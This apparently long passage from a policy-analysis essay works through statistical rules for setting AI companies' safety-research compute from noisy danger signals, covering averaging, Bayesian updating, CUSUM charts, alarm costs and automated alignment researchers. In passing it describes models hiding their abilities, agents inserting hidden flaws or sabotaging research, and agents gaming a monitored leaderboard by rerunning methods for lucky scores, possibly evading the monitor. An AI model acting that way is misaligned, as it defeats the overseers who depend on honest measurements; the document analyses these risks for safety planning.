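Averaging three independent signals (ρ = 0) reduces the standard deviation to 0.58 of a single signal's. If ρ is 0.6, it falls only to 0.86. In the running example, where each signal has a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of three would have a standard deviation of 4.6 points if ρ is 0 and 6.9 if ρ is 0.6. Under Rule B, the error in the safety share would be 3.2 or 4.8 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for one signal.

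As the number of signals n grows, the standard deviation of the error in their average approaches √ρ times that of a single signal, which is 0.77 times when ρ is 0.6. Averaging just two signals with a correlation of 0.1 reduces it to 0.74 times. So a company would gain more from finding one signal with a different source of error than from adding a hundred benchmarks that resemble the one it has.

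If the signals' errors are independent and unbiased, the most accurate index weights each signal in proportion to 1 divided by its error variance. For example, if three signals have errors with standard deviations of 4, 8 and 8, equal weights give an index with a standard deviation of 4, the same as the most accurate signal alone. Giving that signal a weight of two thirds and each of the others one sixth reduces the standard deviation to about 3.3, the lowest possible.

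A company can't estimate these weights from each signal's past fluctuations alone. A saturated test gives nearly the same reading every time, so it looks very accurate, and the formula would give it most of the weight even though it had stopped working.

An index can also obscure one alarming signal. If four signals read 40 and a fifth reads 95, their average is 51. Under Rule A the safety share stays at 5 percent, and under Rule B it is 19.7 percent. These shares would be reasonable if all five signals measured the same thing and the fifth reading was probably an error. If the fifth signal measures attempts to sabotage research, low readings on the other four do little to reduce the concern.

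The company could base the share on the highest signal instead, but random error would then push the share up. The highest of three independent readings with a standard deviation of 8 is on average 6.8 points above the true level, and the excess grows with more signals. A compromise is to use the average unless one signal is far above it. For example, under Rule B the company could use the average or the highest reading minus 20, whichever is greater. In the case above, it would use 75 and set the safety share at 36.5 percent. With a margin of 20 points, noise alone would rarely raise the highest reading enough to replace the average, and the share would still change without jumps.

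### Updating a probability

Bayesian updating treats each signal as evidence for or against a claim, such as the claim that the danger level has been reached. It starts from a prior probability, stated as odds, and multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each signal. The ratio is the probability of the signal's result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In the three-signal example, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.1, or 7, and silence has a ratio of 0.3 / 0.9, or one third.

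A prior probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. If two signals give an alarm and the third is silent, the new odds are

1/9 × 7 × 7 × 1/3 = 1.81

which is a probability of 64 percent. The last column of the table uses this probability, p, in an invented continuous schedule that sets the safety share at 5 + 35p percent.

| Alarms out of three | Probability, from a 10% prior | Probability, from a 1% prior | Safety share, from a 10% prior |
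|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 8% | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 64% | 14% | 27.6% |
| 3 | 97% | 78% | 39.1% |

One alarm leaves the probability slightly lower than before, because the two silent signals outweigh it. A rule that responds to any one alarm would still raise the safety share. When the signals are equally good, the counting rules are special cases of this method. With a 10 percent prior, a trigger set at a probability of 50 percent goes off when at least two of the three signals give an alarm, and a trigger set at 5 percent goes off when any one does.

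The method works for both kinds of rule, and it handles weak evidence well. Suppose staff polls would report a large speed-up 90 percent of the time if AI had doubled the pace of progress, and 75 percent of the time if it hadn't. Such a report has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so it raises a 10 percent probability only to about 12 percent. An index would have to give the polls a fixed weight, and a reported 12-fold speed-up could still dominate the index.

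But the result depends heavily on the prior. Two alarms out of three imply a probability of 64 percent for someone who started at 10 percent, and 14 percent for someone who started at 1 percent. People who disagree about AI risk would therefore have to agree on a starting point, which if-then commitments were supposed to make unnecessary. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the signals are independent. If all three repeat the same evidence, three alarms justify a ratio of 7, not 343, and someone who started at 10 percent should end at 44 percent instead of 97.

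A Bayesian network can represent such dependence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these networks to judge when AI has made cyberattacks intolerably risky. Each node is a variable, such as the quality of AI-written attack code, with a probability for each of its possible states. Arrows show which variables affect which others. When new evidence changes one node, an algorithm updates the rest, including a final node whose states might be low, medium, high and intolerable.

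In the example with the shared fault, the network would have a node for whether the model hides its abilities, with arrows to all three signals. Three silent signals would then be less reassuring. If false alarms remain independent, silence from all three reduces a 10 percent probability to about 3 percent, rather than 0.4 percent.

Jackson and colleagues would fill gaps in the data with expert opinion, which counts as a certain number of imaginary observations. For example, experts might estimate that AI agents insert a hidden flaw in 20 percent of certain tests, and this estimate might count as 10 tests. If a company then runs 30 real tests and finds flaws in 12, the new estimate is (2 + 12) / (10 + 30), or 35 percent. The expert opinion matters less as tests accumulate.

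They argue that existing cyber thresholds rely too much on strict cut-offs and should use probabilities instead. A network would also let a company work out which change in a single variable would bring it closest to a threshold, which could help it choose where to measure more carefully.

The proposal deals with cyberattacks, which at least have records of past incidents, and its worked example is phishing. Jackson and colleagues accept that there may be too little data to fill a complex network, that success-or-failure nodes leave out partial successes, and that someone has to keep revising the structure as threats change. These problems would probably be worse for automated research. A network with 30 guessed probabilities could look more rigorous than a two-of-three rule without being more accurate, though it would at least let outsiders see what the company had guessed.

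### Missing and saturated signals

Any combined rule also needs instructions for when a signal is missing. Suppose three signals read 40, 50 and 75. Their average is 55, and Rule B sets the safety share at 22.5 percent. If the highest reading is missing one month and the company averages the other two, the share falls to 15.5 percent although nothing has become safer. Keeping the last known reading for a few months avoids the drop, but that reading becomes too low if danger is growing quickly.

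If one signal fails under a two-of-three rule, the company has to decide whether one or both of the remaining signals must give an alarm. Requiring both gives a false alarm rate of 1 percent and a miss rate of 51 percent. Requiring only one gives a false alarm rate of 19 percent and a miss rate of 9 percent. The company should choose before it knows which signal will fail, because afterwards it would know which choice lets it avoid acting.

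In Bayesian updating, a missing signal leaves the odds unchanged only if its absence is unrelated to the danger. Often it is related. Chan and colleagues note that companies may omit or selectively report weak results. If a company would withhold a test result 40 percent of the time when the danger is real and 10 percent of the time otherwise, the missing result has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises a 10 percent probability of danger to 31 percent. Redactions are harder to interpret. McCandlish said Anthropic made its redactions partly to avoid giving other developers a roadmap for going faster, a reason that would apply whether or not the company was close to danger.

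A saturated signal still provides a lower limit. A time horizon of at least 16 hours sets off a trigger at 12 hours but doesn't show whether a model has passed 24. In a continuous schedule, the company could treat the limit as the reading, which makes the share too low, or assume that the signal has kept rising at its earlier rate. Assuming a continued rise is safer when other signals are still rising, but the longer the company does so, the more the share depends on a forecast.

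The company will eventually have to replace the test, ideally while the old one still works. It can then run both tests on the same models and use the average difference to convert new scores to the old scale. If the new test scores the same models 14 points lower on average, a later score of 50 counts as 64. But any error in this adjustment biases every later reading. If both tests have independent errors with a standard deviation of 8 points, the estimated difference has a standard error of 11.3 points when measured on one model and 5.7 when averaged over four.

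## False alarms and missed alarms

However a company combines its signals, the result will contain some error, so a threshold trigger will sometimes go off too early and sometimes too late. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and missed alarms more common. The company can't reduce both without better measurements, so it has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one missed alarm.

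In the running example, suppose the danger justifies the higher safety share once the true signal reaches 60, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 8 points. The table gives the chance that a single reading causes a false alarm or a missed alarm at different thresholds.

| Threshold | False alarm when the true signal is 52 | Missed alarm when it is 68 |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 50% | 2% |
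| 56 | 31% | 7% |
| 60 (Rule A) | 16% | 16% |
| 64 | 7% | 31% |
| 68 | 2% | 50% |

### The cost rule

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that the danger level has been reached, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed alarm. If the company raises the share, its expected loss from being wrong is (1 − p) × C_F. If it leaves the share alone, the expected loss is p × C_M. Raising the share is therefore better when

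p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a false alarm and a missed alarm are equally harmful, the company should act when danger is more likely than not. If a missed alarm is ten times as harmful, the company should act when the probability of danger exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. If a missed alarm is a hundred times as harmful, the threshold is about 1 percent.

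To turn this probability into a threshold on the signal, the company also needs a prior. Suppose the true signal is either 52 or 68, and the company gives 68 a prior probability of 10 percent. With normally distributed errors, a reading of x multiplies the odds of danger by e^((x − 60)/4), so the company should act when

x > 60 + 4 × ln(9 × C_F / C_M)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, this gives a threshold of 59.6, almost exactly Rule A's. If the two are equally bad, it gives 68.8, and if a miss is a hundred times as bad, it gives 50.4. But someone who started from a prior of 1 percent would wait for a reading of 69.2 even at the ten-to-one ratio, so two people who agree on how bad each error is can still want thresholds almost 10 points apart.

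C_M is only the part of the loss from a catastrophe that a higher safety share would have prevented. If a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, but the extra safety work would prevent only one in a hundred catastrophes, C_M is ten times C_F and the bar is back at 9 percent.

There is no agreement on how bad a false alarm or a missed alarm is. Koessler and colleagues point out that anyone setting an acceptable level of risk has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of precautions should count, and choose how to handle uncertainty in each. Some industries have settled on very low levels. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI company that acted once the probability of danger reached 1 in 10,000 would be treating a missed alarm as about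 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models trail the leading ones, also sets its thresholds low as a deliberate precaution. A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability has to put the required safeguards in place or halt.

A low threshold can make most alarms false even when the company has set it correctly. Suppose the company takes 1,000 readings under Rule A, 900 at a true signal of 52 and 100 at 68. The first group produces about 143 alarms and the second about 84, so 63 percent of all alarms are false. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the company should accept this, although it may find the policy hard to defend to staff whose projects keep losing compute.

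### What each error costs

A false alarm delays products. Rule A's jump to 40 percent slows capability research by between a fifth and 37 percent, so a false alarm that lasts three months would set the company back 19 to 34 days. A company only two months ahead of its rivals could lose a third to a half of its lead.

Safety research done during a false alarm can still protect later models, which makes up for some of the loss. But it doesn't undo the disruption or win back a lead that a rival has already taken.

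False alarms also weaken trust in the rule. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* warns that, in public health, too many false alarms may make a real one less credible. In its simulations, a detector designed to give one false alarm per 400 normal readings gave one about every 267 in one setting, because it treated changing background conditions as constant. In an AI company, managers who had seen several false alarms would have a good argument for raising the threshold, and that argument would be just as persuasive shortly before a real danger.

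After a missed alarm, the company keeps running and improving dangerous systems while devoting only 5 percent of its research compute to safety. The added risk depends on how long this lasts. Suppose these systems bring a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each month, and a higher safety share would halve it. Missing the danger for one month then adds 1 percentage point to the risk, and missing it for a year adds about 10.

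C_M is therefore larger for a company that tests twice a year than for one that tests every month, since the next test is the first chance to correct a miss. A false alarm also lasts longer when tests are rare, but the company can end it by ordering an extra test, which it has no particular reason to do after a miss.

### The two rules with noisy readings

The same noise affects Rule A and Rule B very differently. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations, in percentage points.

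| True signal | Rule A: chance of a 40% share | Rule A: average share | Rule B: average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 16% | 10.6% (12.8) | 20.4% (5.6) |
| 60 | 50% | 22.5% (17.5) | 26.0% (5.6) |
| 68 | 84% | 34.4% (12.8) | 31.4% (5.3) |

In any one month, Rule A sets the share at either 5 or 40 percent, although its average over many readings rises smoothly with the true signal, much as a continuous schedule's does. At a true signal of 52, Rule A usually gives 5 percent but gives 40 percent in about one month in six, while Rule B mostly gives between 15 and 26 percent.

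Rule B's average safety share at 52 is almost twice Rule A's. This explains at least some of its large apparent advantage, because a larger share would reduce the harm from missed alarms under any rule. To compare the rules at equal average shares, we can lower Rule A's threshold to 53.2, which raises its average at this signal to 20.4 percent. Rule A's share then jumps to 40 percent on 44 percent of readings, and its standard deviation rises to 17.4 points.

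The result is similar for a steady climb from 30 to 80. With Rule A's threshold at 55, the safety share averages 22.5 percent over the climb under both rules, with or without noise. Noise typically moves the share by about 10.5 points under Rule A and 5 under Rule B.

The value of this steadiness depends on how quickly returns to the safety share diminish. Suppose monthly safety output grows with the square root of the safety share, and the standard for comparison is a constant share of 20.4 percent. At a true signal of 52, Rule B achieves 99 percent of the standard output. Rule A, with its threshold at 53.2, achieves 89 percent, because the extra output in months at 40 percent doesn't make up for the output lost in months at 5 percent. If output were proportional to the share, both rules would achieve 100 percent. With diminishing returns, Rule B's smoothness therefore gives it a modest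 advantage, before counting the disruption of moving a third of the company's research compute back and forth.

### Repeated tests and CUSUM

A 16 percent chance of a false alarm may be tolerable for a single test, but the company tests every month. If the true signal stays at 52 and the errors are independent, Rule A has an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the company would have to raise the threshold to 73. If the true signal then rose from 52 to 60, the alarm would take an average of 19 months to go off.

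The trigger is slow because it judges each reading alone and ignores the ones before it. Five readings in a row at 65 are strong evidence that the signal has risen from 52, yet none of them reaches 73. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for adding up such evidence. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures, explains how it works. In the running example, the steps would be:

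1. Choose a normal level and the size of the rise to detect. Here they are 52 and 8 points.
2. From each reading, subtract the normal level plus half the rise, which is 56.
3. Add the result to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the sum exceeds a limit. A limit of five standard deviations is 40 points here.

As a formula,

new sum = max(0, old sum + reading − 56)

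Suppose eight monthly readings come in as follows.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 50 | 58 | 61 | 63 | 57 | 66 | 64 | 68 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 15 | 25 | 33 | 45 |

The alarm comes in month 8. While the true signal stays at 52, subtracting 56 from each monthly reading lowers the sum by 4 points a month on average, so only a run of high readings can raise it to 40. Resetting the sum to zero whenever it falls below zero stops a long quiet period from cancelling out later evidence of danger.

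The sum was last at zero in month 1, so the rise probably began just after that. The readings since then average 62.4. A company with a continuous schedule could use that average as its estimate in Rule B, which would give a safety share of 27.7 percent.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares CUSUM with other methods. The table gives the average number of readings before an alarm. If the signal hasn't changed, every alarm is false, so a longer wait is better. After a change, the wait is the detection delay. The last column shows results for a method that uses a weighted average of past readings.

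| Change in the signal, in standard deviations | One reading more than 3 standard deviations from normal | CUSUM | CUSUM with a head start | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 430 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38.0 | 28.7 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

CUSUM detects a change of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the single-reading trigger, and gives fewer false alarms. For very large changes, the single-reading trigger is slightly faster than ordinary CUSUM. A head start means starting the CUSUM sum at half the limit, so that less evidence is needed to set off an alarm. Factories use a head start after restarting a process that they may not have fixed. An AI company could use one when it starts to run a new model.

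A delay of ten readings lasts ten minutes for a machine that measures a part every minute. It lasts ten months with monthly readings, and five years with one test every six months, the longest gap that METR's template allows. The steep rise in Anthropic's automation figure took only six months.

A company could shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms. One false alarm every 465 months, or 39 years, is a stricter standard than any AI company needs. Bourazas lists the limits for different false-alarm intervals and gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which we can use to calculate the delays for a rise of one standard deviation. This version of CUSUM detects only rises.

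| Average interval between false alarms | Limit, in standard deviations | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 readings | 2.2 | 4.9 readings |
| 200 readings | 3.5 | 7.4 readings |
| 1,000 readings | 5.1 | 10.5 readings |

Accepting 20 times as many false alarms only halves the delay. Even a company that tolerates a false alarm about every four years would need about five months to notice an 8-point rise. Less noisy readings would help more. If the standard deviation fell from 8 points to 4, an 8-point rise would be two standard deviations, and a CUSUM tuned to a rise of that size would detect it in about two readings, with the same interval between false alarms.

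Real danger might also grow steadily instead of jumping. If the true signal climbs from 52 by 3 points a month, and the readings happen to be exact, the CUSUM with the lowest limit in the table raises an alarm in month 5, at a signal of 67. Rule A would have raised one in month 3, at 61, but it would also have given a false alarm about every six months while the signal stayed at 52.

CUSUM performs as published only under several conditions. It best detects changes of the size the company chose in advance, but nobody knows how large the important change will be. One solution is to run several detectors at once, but their false alarms add up. *Design and Analysis of Simultaneous Control Charting Schemes* (Abeygunawardana, 2007) started with a CUSUM that gave a false alarm every 1,000 readings. Adding a single-reading trigger with the same interval cut the combined interval to 510, and adding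 a second CUSUM cut it to about 384. The interval hardly changed beyond five detectors. Four CUSUMs and a single-reading trigger must each have an interval of 1,115 on their own to keep the combined interval at 370.

The errors also have to be independent from one reading to the next. Bourazas gives the example of a CUSUM designed to raise a false alarm every 200 readings. If successive readings have a correlation of 0.5, it raises one every 38 readings. Readings of AI systems could easily be this correlated, because a company tends to reuse the same tests and AI raters for months. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from earlier ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors.

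The most serious difficulty with CUSUM is that it needs a normal level, and most measures of AI capability keep rising. Watching for departures from the trend wouldn't solve this, because a steady climb would soon count as normal, as with the credit gap. CUSUM seems better suited to counts of incidents, because these ought to stay low. If a company normally finds four serious incidents a month and wants to detect a doubling to eight, the formula for counts subtracts about 5.8 from each month's number and adds the result to the running sum.

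### The delay from averaging

Averaging the signal before putting it into a continuous schedule causes the same kind of delay, although there is no alarm to be late. In the weighted average from the textbook's table, known as an EWMA, each new reading gets a fixed weight w:

new average = w × reading + (1 − w) × old average

The table shows what this does to Rule B when the true signal rises by 3 points a month. All errors are in percentage points of safety share, and the last column combines noise and lag into one typical error.

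| Weight on the latest reading | Noise in the share | Lag in the share | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no averaging) | 5.6 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 8.4 | 8.6 |

Moderate averaging is best here. With a weight of 0.2, the share looks very steady, but it stays 8.4 points too low for as long as the signal keeps rising. If the signal rises twice as fast, every lag doubles while the noise stays the same. The company should therefore average less when it expects danger to grow quickly, and it has to decide this before the fast rise begins.

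Averaging readings twice makes things worse, because old readings can then get more weight than new ones. In *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods*, Knoth, Woodall and colleagues (2021) found this problem in many of the dozens of methods they reviewed that feed one average into another. If a company applies a weight of 0.2 twice to monthly readings, the latest reading counts for 4 percent of the result, while those from three and four months earlier count for about 8 percent each.

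Such methods looked good in published comparisons partly because the comparisons assumed that the change happened as soon as monitoring began, when the average contained no older readings to slow its response. A company could use such a method by accident if it smoothed an index that an outside evaluator had already smoothed. Knoth and colleagues also note that a plain moving average, which gives the last few readings equal weight, is less sensitive to small changes than an EWMA or CUSUM.

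### Early warnings of banking crises

Economists have tried for decades to predict banking crises from noisy signals. A common way to score an indicator is the noise-to-signal ratio, which the economists Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart made popular in the 1990s:

ratio = share of calm periods with a false alarm / share of pre-crisis periods with a correct alarm

Lower scores are better, and a useless indicator scores 1. Rule A's threshold of 60 scores 0.16 / 0.84, or 0.19, at true signals of 52 and 68.

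The ratio can be a misleading guide to setting a threshold, because indicators can score well on it just by rarely giving an alarm. A threshold of 76 would score about 0.01, far better than Rule A, but would miss the danger 84 percent of the time. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and the prior is 10 percent, the expected loss per reading is almost three times as high at 76 as at 60.

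Drehmann and Juselius (2014), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, judge indicators by what a policymaker needs. They allow for policymakers who can't easily assess the costs and benefits of acting, and require warnings to be well timed and stable. The credit gap and the debt service ratio, which compares borrowers' interest and repayments with their income, consistently beat the other indicators. The credit gap performed best well ahead of a crisis and the debt service ratio closer to it.

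Coudert and Idier (2017) want banking regulators to be warned one to three years before a crisis, because raising capital requirements just before one would make banks' situation worse. Counting a warning from the last month as correct would improve the noise-to-signal ratio, even though regulators couldn't use that warning. A company should likewise decide how early an alarm must come to count as a success.

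Early-warning models for financial crises often failed on data that economists hadn't used to build them, according to *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises*. Researchers had fitted many of the models to one crisis or a group of similar ones, such as the Asian crisis of 1997, and had picked the indicators afterwards. The published results therefore exaggerated how well the models could have predicted a crisis in real time.

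AI companies have no past losses of control to test their signals on, but they could use lesser events. For example, before relying on an automation index, a company could record at what reading it expects its agents to break rules more often, then check whether they do. Success would show only that the index predicts minor incidents, which may have different causes from a loss of control.

### Whether continuous schedules avoid the trade-off

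A continuous schedule has no single alarm that can be true or false, but measurement error still gives it the wrong share. If every reading is 8 points too high, Rule A sets the share 35 points too high when the true signal is between 52 and 60, and correctly everywhere else. The total error over the whole scale is 8 × 35, or 280.

Under Rule B, the share is 5.6 points too high whenever the true signal is between 30 and 72. In the 8 points on either side of that range, the error averages 2.8. The total is 42 × 5.6 + 16 × 2.8, which is also 280.

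The totals match for any rule whose share never falls as the signal rises. If the share rises by J in total and the reading is wrong by e points, the error added up over the scale is always J × e. So if the true signal is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, smoothing the rule replaces rare large errors with frequent small ones and leaves the average error over the scale unchanged.

Which of these is better depends on how the loss grows with the size of the error. The table shows the total loss over the scale under four assumptions about that growth. The units differ between rows, so only values within a row can be compared.

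| Cost of an error | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| The same for any size | 8 | 58 |
| Square root of its size | 47 | 125 |
| Proportional to its size | 280 | 280 |
| Square of its size | 9,800 | 1,484 |

The harm from an error probably grows faster than the error itself in most cases. A company can usually take 5 points of compute from its least useful projects, while losing 35 points would stop important ones. Diminishing returns to safety research have the same effect. Both favour a continuous schedule. Fixed losses, such as those from reorganising teams, favour a trigger, because they can make small errors nearly as harmful as large ones, and Rule B produces small errors all the time.

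These totals compare each rule with what it would do if the readings were exact. If danger begins at 60, Rule B gives the wrong share even with exact readings. At a true signal of 52, it gives safety 15.4 points more than the 5 percent that would be enough. At 68, it gives 8.4 points less than the 40 percent that the danger justifies. Rule A's error averages 5.6 points in each case, all of it from the one month in six when noise puts the reading on the wrong side of the threshold. If harm is proportional to the error, Rule A does about twice as well as Rule B over these two cases. If harm grows with the square of the error, they come out nearly even. The case for a continuous schedule is therefore weaker if danger begins sharply at a level the company knows.

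The ramp's starting point also affects the balance between the two errors. If Rule B's ramp ran from 20 to 70 instead of 30 to 80, the shortfall at 68 would shrink from 8.4 points to 1.4, but the excess at 52 would grow from 15.4 points to 22.4. A company that considers a miss much worse than a false alarm should start the ramp earlier, for the same reason that it would lower a trigger's threshold.

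## Lead time and the growth of alignment work

Even a rule that reads the danger correctly can act too late, because safety work takes time to organise and carry out. The total delay, L, has four parts:

- measurement, from a change in the danger to a reading that shows it
- decision, from the reading to an order to raise the safety share
- reallocation, from the order to the point where compute and staff have moved
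- research, from the start of the new work to a safeguard the company can use

Reallocation and research together make up the ramp-up time. The calculations below assume 2, 1, 3 and 2 months for the four parts, or 8 months in all. These numbers are invented, but some public evidence exists on each part.

Anthropic took about two months to publish its July automation figures. A rate of change takes longer to measure than a level because it requires data collected over time. The Indian Express reports that METR dates the faster improvement of Anthropic's models from October 2025, a finding METR published 13 months later, on 5 November 2026. Anthropic could see its own data much sooner, so a rule that waits for outside confirmation triggers later than one that uses internal data.

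Decisions can be quick once the evidence is ready. OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed a threshold 25 days after its first warning about the model. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic declared that its own threshold had been met.

Compute is probably faster to reallocate than staff, since the same chips can run either kind of research. The best public clue about how quickly staff can be reallocated is Anthropic's two-month delay in training its next model, which let it move people to security and monitoring. The delay doesn't show how soon those people became useful in their new jobs.

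Research time varies most, from days for some problems to an unknown number of years for others.

### When a trigger has to act

Suppose the signal doubles every D months. L months before it reaches the danger level, it still has L/D doublings to go, so the company has to act when

signal = danger level × 2^(−L/D)

With a delay of 8 months and a doubling time of 4 months, the company has to act at a quarter of the danger level. The table gives the trigger level for other cases, as a percentage of the danger level.

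| Doubling time | Delay of 4 months | Delay of 8 months | Delay of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 67% | 45% | 30% |
| 4 months | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 3.5 months | 45% | 21% | 9% |
| 89 days | 39% | 15% | 6% |

The doubling times of 7 and 3.5 months come from *metr time horizons now 10x year*, which compares the original trend in METR's time horizons with a newer, faster one. It warns that METR's tasks cover only coding, which AI companies focus on heavily, though a broader index of capabilities also began rising faster in early 2024.

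The lead time a trigger gives is proportional to the signal's doubling time, so a company that misjudges the doubling time misjudges its lead time by the same factor. Suppose a company needs 8 months to prepare safeguards and expects the signal to double every 7 months. It sets its trigger at 45 percent of the danger level. If the signal actually doubles every 3.5 months, it reaches the danger level 4 months after the trigger, and the safeguards are 4 months late.

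When growth is fast, a company loses less time by misjudging the danger level. If danger begins at half the level it expected, the company loses one doubling time, which is 7 months on the slow trend and 3.5 months on the fast one. So when growth is fast, shortening the delay can matter more than estimating the danger level precisely.

In the running example, suppose 12 points on the signal scale represent one doubling and danger begins at 60. A signal that doubles every four months then rises by 3 points a month, and a trigger with an 8-month delay has to act at 36. Rule A acts at 60, so its safeguards would be ready only when the signal reached 84.

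### How far a continuous schedule falls behind

Under a continuous schedule, the company chases a moving target. A simple assumption is that each month it closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the actual safety share and the target:

change in share per month = (target − share) / τ

The time constant τ measures how slowly the company reallocates. If the target did not change, the company would close 63 percent of the gap in τ months.

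If the target rises by g points a month, the gap grows until the share is rising just as fast as the target. This happens when gap / τ = g, so the lasting shortfall is

shortfall = g × τ

For example, if the signal rises by 5 points a month, Rule B's target rises by 3.5. With a τ of 3 months, the share is 6.6 points behind the target after three months, 9.1 after six, and eventually 10.5.

A trigger has the same difficulty after it goes off. The table shows both rules for a signal that starts at 30 and rises by 5 points a month, leaving out measurement and decision delays for now.

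| Month | Signal | Rule A: target | Rule A: actual share | Rule B: target | Rule B: actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 40% | 5% | 26% | 16.9% |
| 8 | 70 | 40% | 22.0% | 33% | 23.2% |
| 10 | 80 | 40% | 30.8% | 40% | 29.9% |
| 12 | 90 | 40% | 35.3% | 40% | 34.8% |

When the signal reaches 60, Rule B has already more than tripled the safety share, while Rule A has only just triggered an increase. Rule A's share overtakes Rule B's before month 9, but by month 10 Rule A has still produced only 63 point-months of extra safety work, compared with 100 for Rule B. A point-month is one percentage point of research compute for one month. Lowering Rule A's threshold to 55, which gives the two rules the same planned work over the climb, raises its total to 90.

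Measurement and decision delays add to the shortfall. If together they take three months, Rule B's actual share in month 10 is 20 percent, half of what its formula calls for.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents could shorten the research part of the delay. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 agents could train misbehaviour out of smaller models. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth).

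For each failure, four agents surveyed the existing research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, used it to train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. A forum and a leaderboard let the agents build on each other's work. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected any method that clearly reduced the target model's general abilities.

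The top method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven failures that these ideas covered, the agents found a better method, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and picking the best of about 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' results. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. In a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

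Running five agents for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, at roughly $4 an hour per agent, and training 150 methods takes about 75 GPU-hours. A company could pay for this work many times over without noticeably raising its safety share.

In a further test, closer to what a company would need, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it raised the early version's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65 percent. The released model, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 percent.

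These results suggest that automated research can mitigate known, measurable failures in days. They are weaker evidence that the fixes are good enough to rely on. The check on general abilities could miss a drop of about 10 points, and the models' instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. The monitor caught cheating in 2.4 percent of the methods, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. A more capable agent might cheat in ways the monitor doesn't catch.

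### What more agents can't speed up

The agents could try so many methods because each trial was short. Five agents tried about 150 methods, or about 30 rounds each. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only during days of agentic work, and may take many long runs to observe reliably. If each trial took two days, 30 rounds would take two months. Adding agents would increase the number of methods tested in each round without making the rounds shorter.

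Human judgement takes time too. Someone has to decide which failures matter and whether a benchmark measures them. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for every benchmark they considered. With four to six safety benchmarks per failure, that comes to at least 2,000 items for the ten failures. A failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so the agents have nothing to improve.

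If agents speed up only the labour in a project by a factor of k, the new project time is

time = waiting + human review + labour / k

Suppose a safety project takes 12 months, with 8 months of labour that agents can do, 2 of waiting for long experiments and 2 of human review. Agents that work ten times as fast would cut the project to 4.8 months, but no increase in their speed could cut it below the 4 months of waiting and review.

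Compute is a separate limit. Small models and short runs need little, but tests on frontier models can need a lot. A company can meet much of this need by moving compute from capability research. Rule B's rise from 5 to 40 percent gives safety research eight times as much compute without any new chips. Beyond that, the company has to use compute that now serves customers or wait for more to be installed.

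Extra agents help most with failures that the company can already measure, and the company could still do much of this work if the safety share rises late. A late rise helps much less with problems that need long experiments or new ways of judging success, so the company should start on those while the signal is still low.

### Three months in Gan's scenario

A late start leaves little time in Gan's full-speed scenario, where the second half of the capability range takes only the last three of the 18 months. Suppose a trigger halfway through that range immediately moved all the customers' compute to safety research. Under Gan's formulas, the hazard at the end of the 18 months would be only about a quarter lower than without the trigger.

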